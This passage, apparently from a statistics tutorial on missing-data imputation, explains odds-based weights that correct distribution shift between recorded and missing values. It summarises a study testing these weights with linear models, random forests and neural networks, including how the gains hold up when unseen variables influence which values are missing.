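| Method B | 3 | 6 | 3.8 | **5.6** |

The weight is the probability that a value is missing divided by the probability that it is recorded, which is 0.11 for quiet hours and 2.33 for busy ones. The 450 recorded quiet hours then count as 50 and the 150 recorded busy hours as 350, matching the number missing in each group. The inverse-probability weights discussed earlier would instead make the recorded hours represent all 1,000 hours.

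Shannon, Liu and Reluga (2026) derive these weights for squared error in *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation*. They use the weights to train imputation methods, which otherwise learn too much from the kinds of cases that are rarely missing. The same reasoning applies to the CRPS, but they tested only methods that fill in a single value and leave probabilistic imputation to future work.

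The proof assumes that a missing value has the same distribution as a recorded one whenever the other observed data are the same. Data that are missing at random do not always satisfy this assumption, as the example with X₁ and X₂ shows. The assumption holds in the main experiments because only variables that are never missing determine which values are missing.

Those experiments used eight data sets with 30% of the values missing in the affected variables, and tested linear models, random forests and neural networks. The probabilities were estimated by logistic regression, and extreme weights were capped. Weighting lowered the root mean squared error by 3% on average and the distance between the true and completed distributions of each variable by 7%. The gains were smaller for the more flexible models. A model that can represent the true relationship everywhere has the same best fit under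 any mix of cases, so weighting only adds noise.

Shannon and colleagues tested what happens when unseen values influence which data are missing. They simulated five variables and let three of them determine whether the other two were missing. They then deleted one of the three, increased its influence step by step, and compared weighted with unweighted linear models. Weighting's advantage in squared error shrank gradually, while its advantage in distribution stayed fairly stable over a wide range. Weighting generally kept helping as long as the recorded variables explained most of the gaps. These results show when weighting remains worthwhile, but not whether the filled-in values were accurate.
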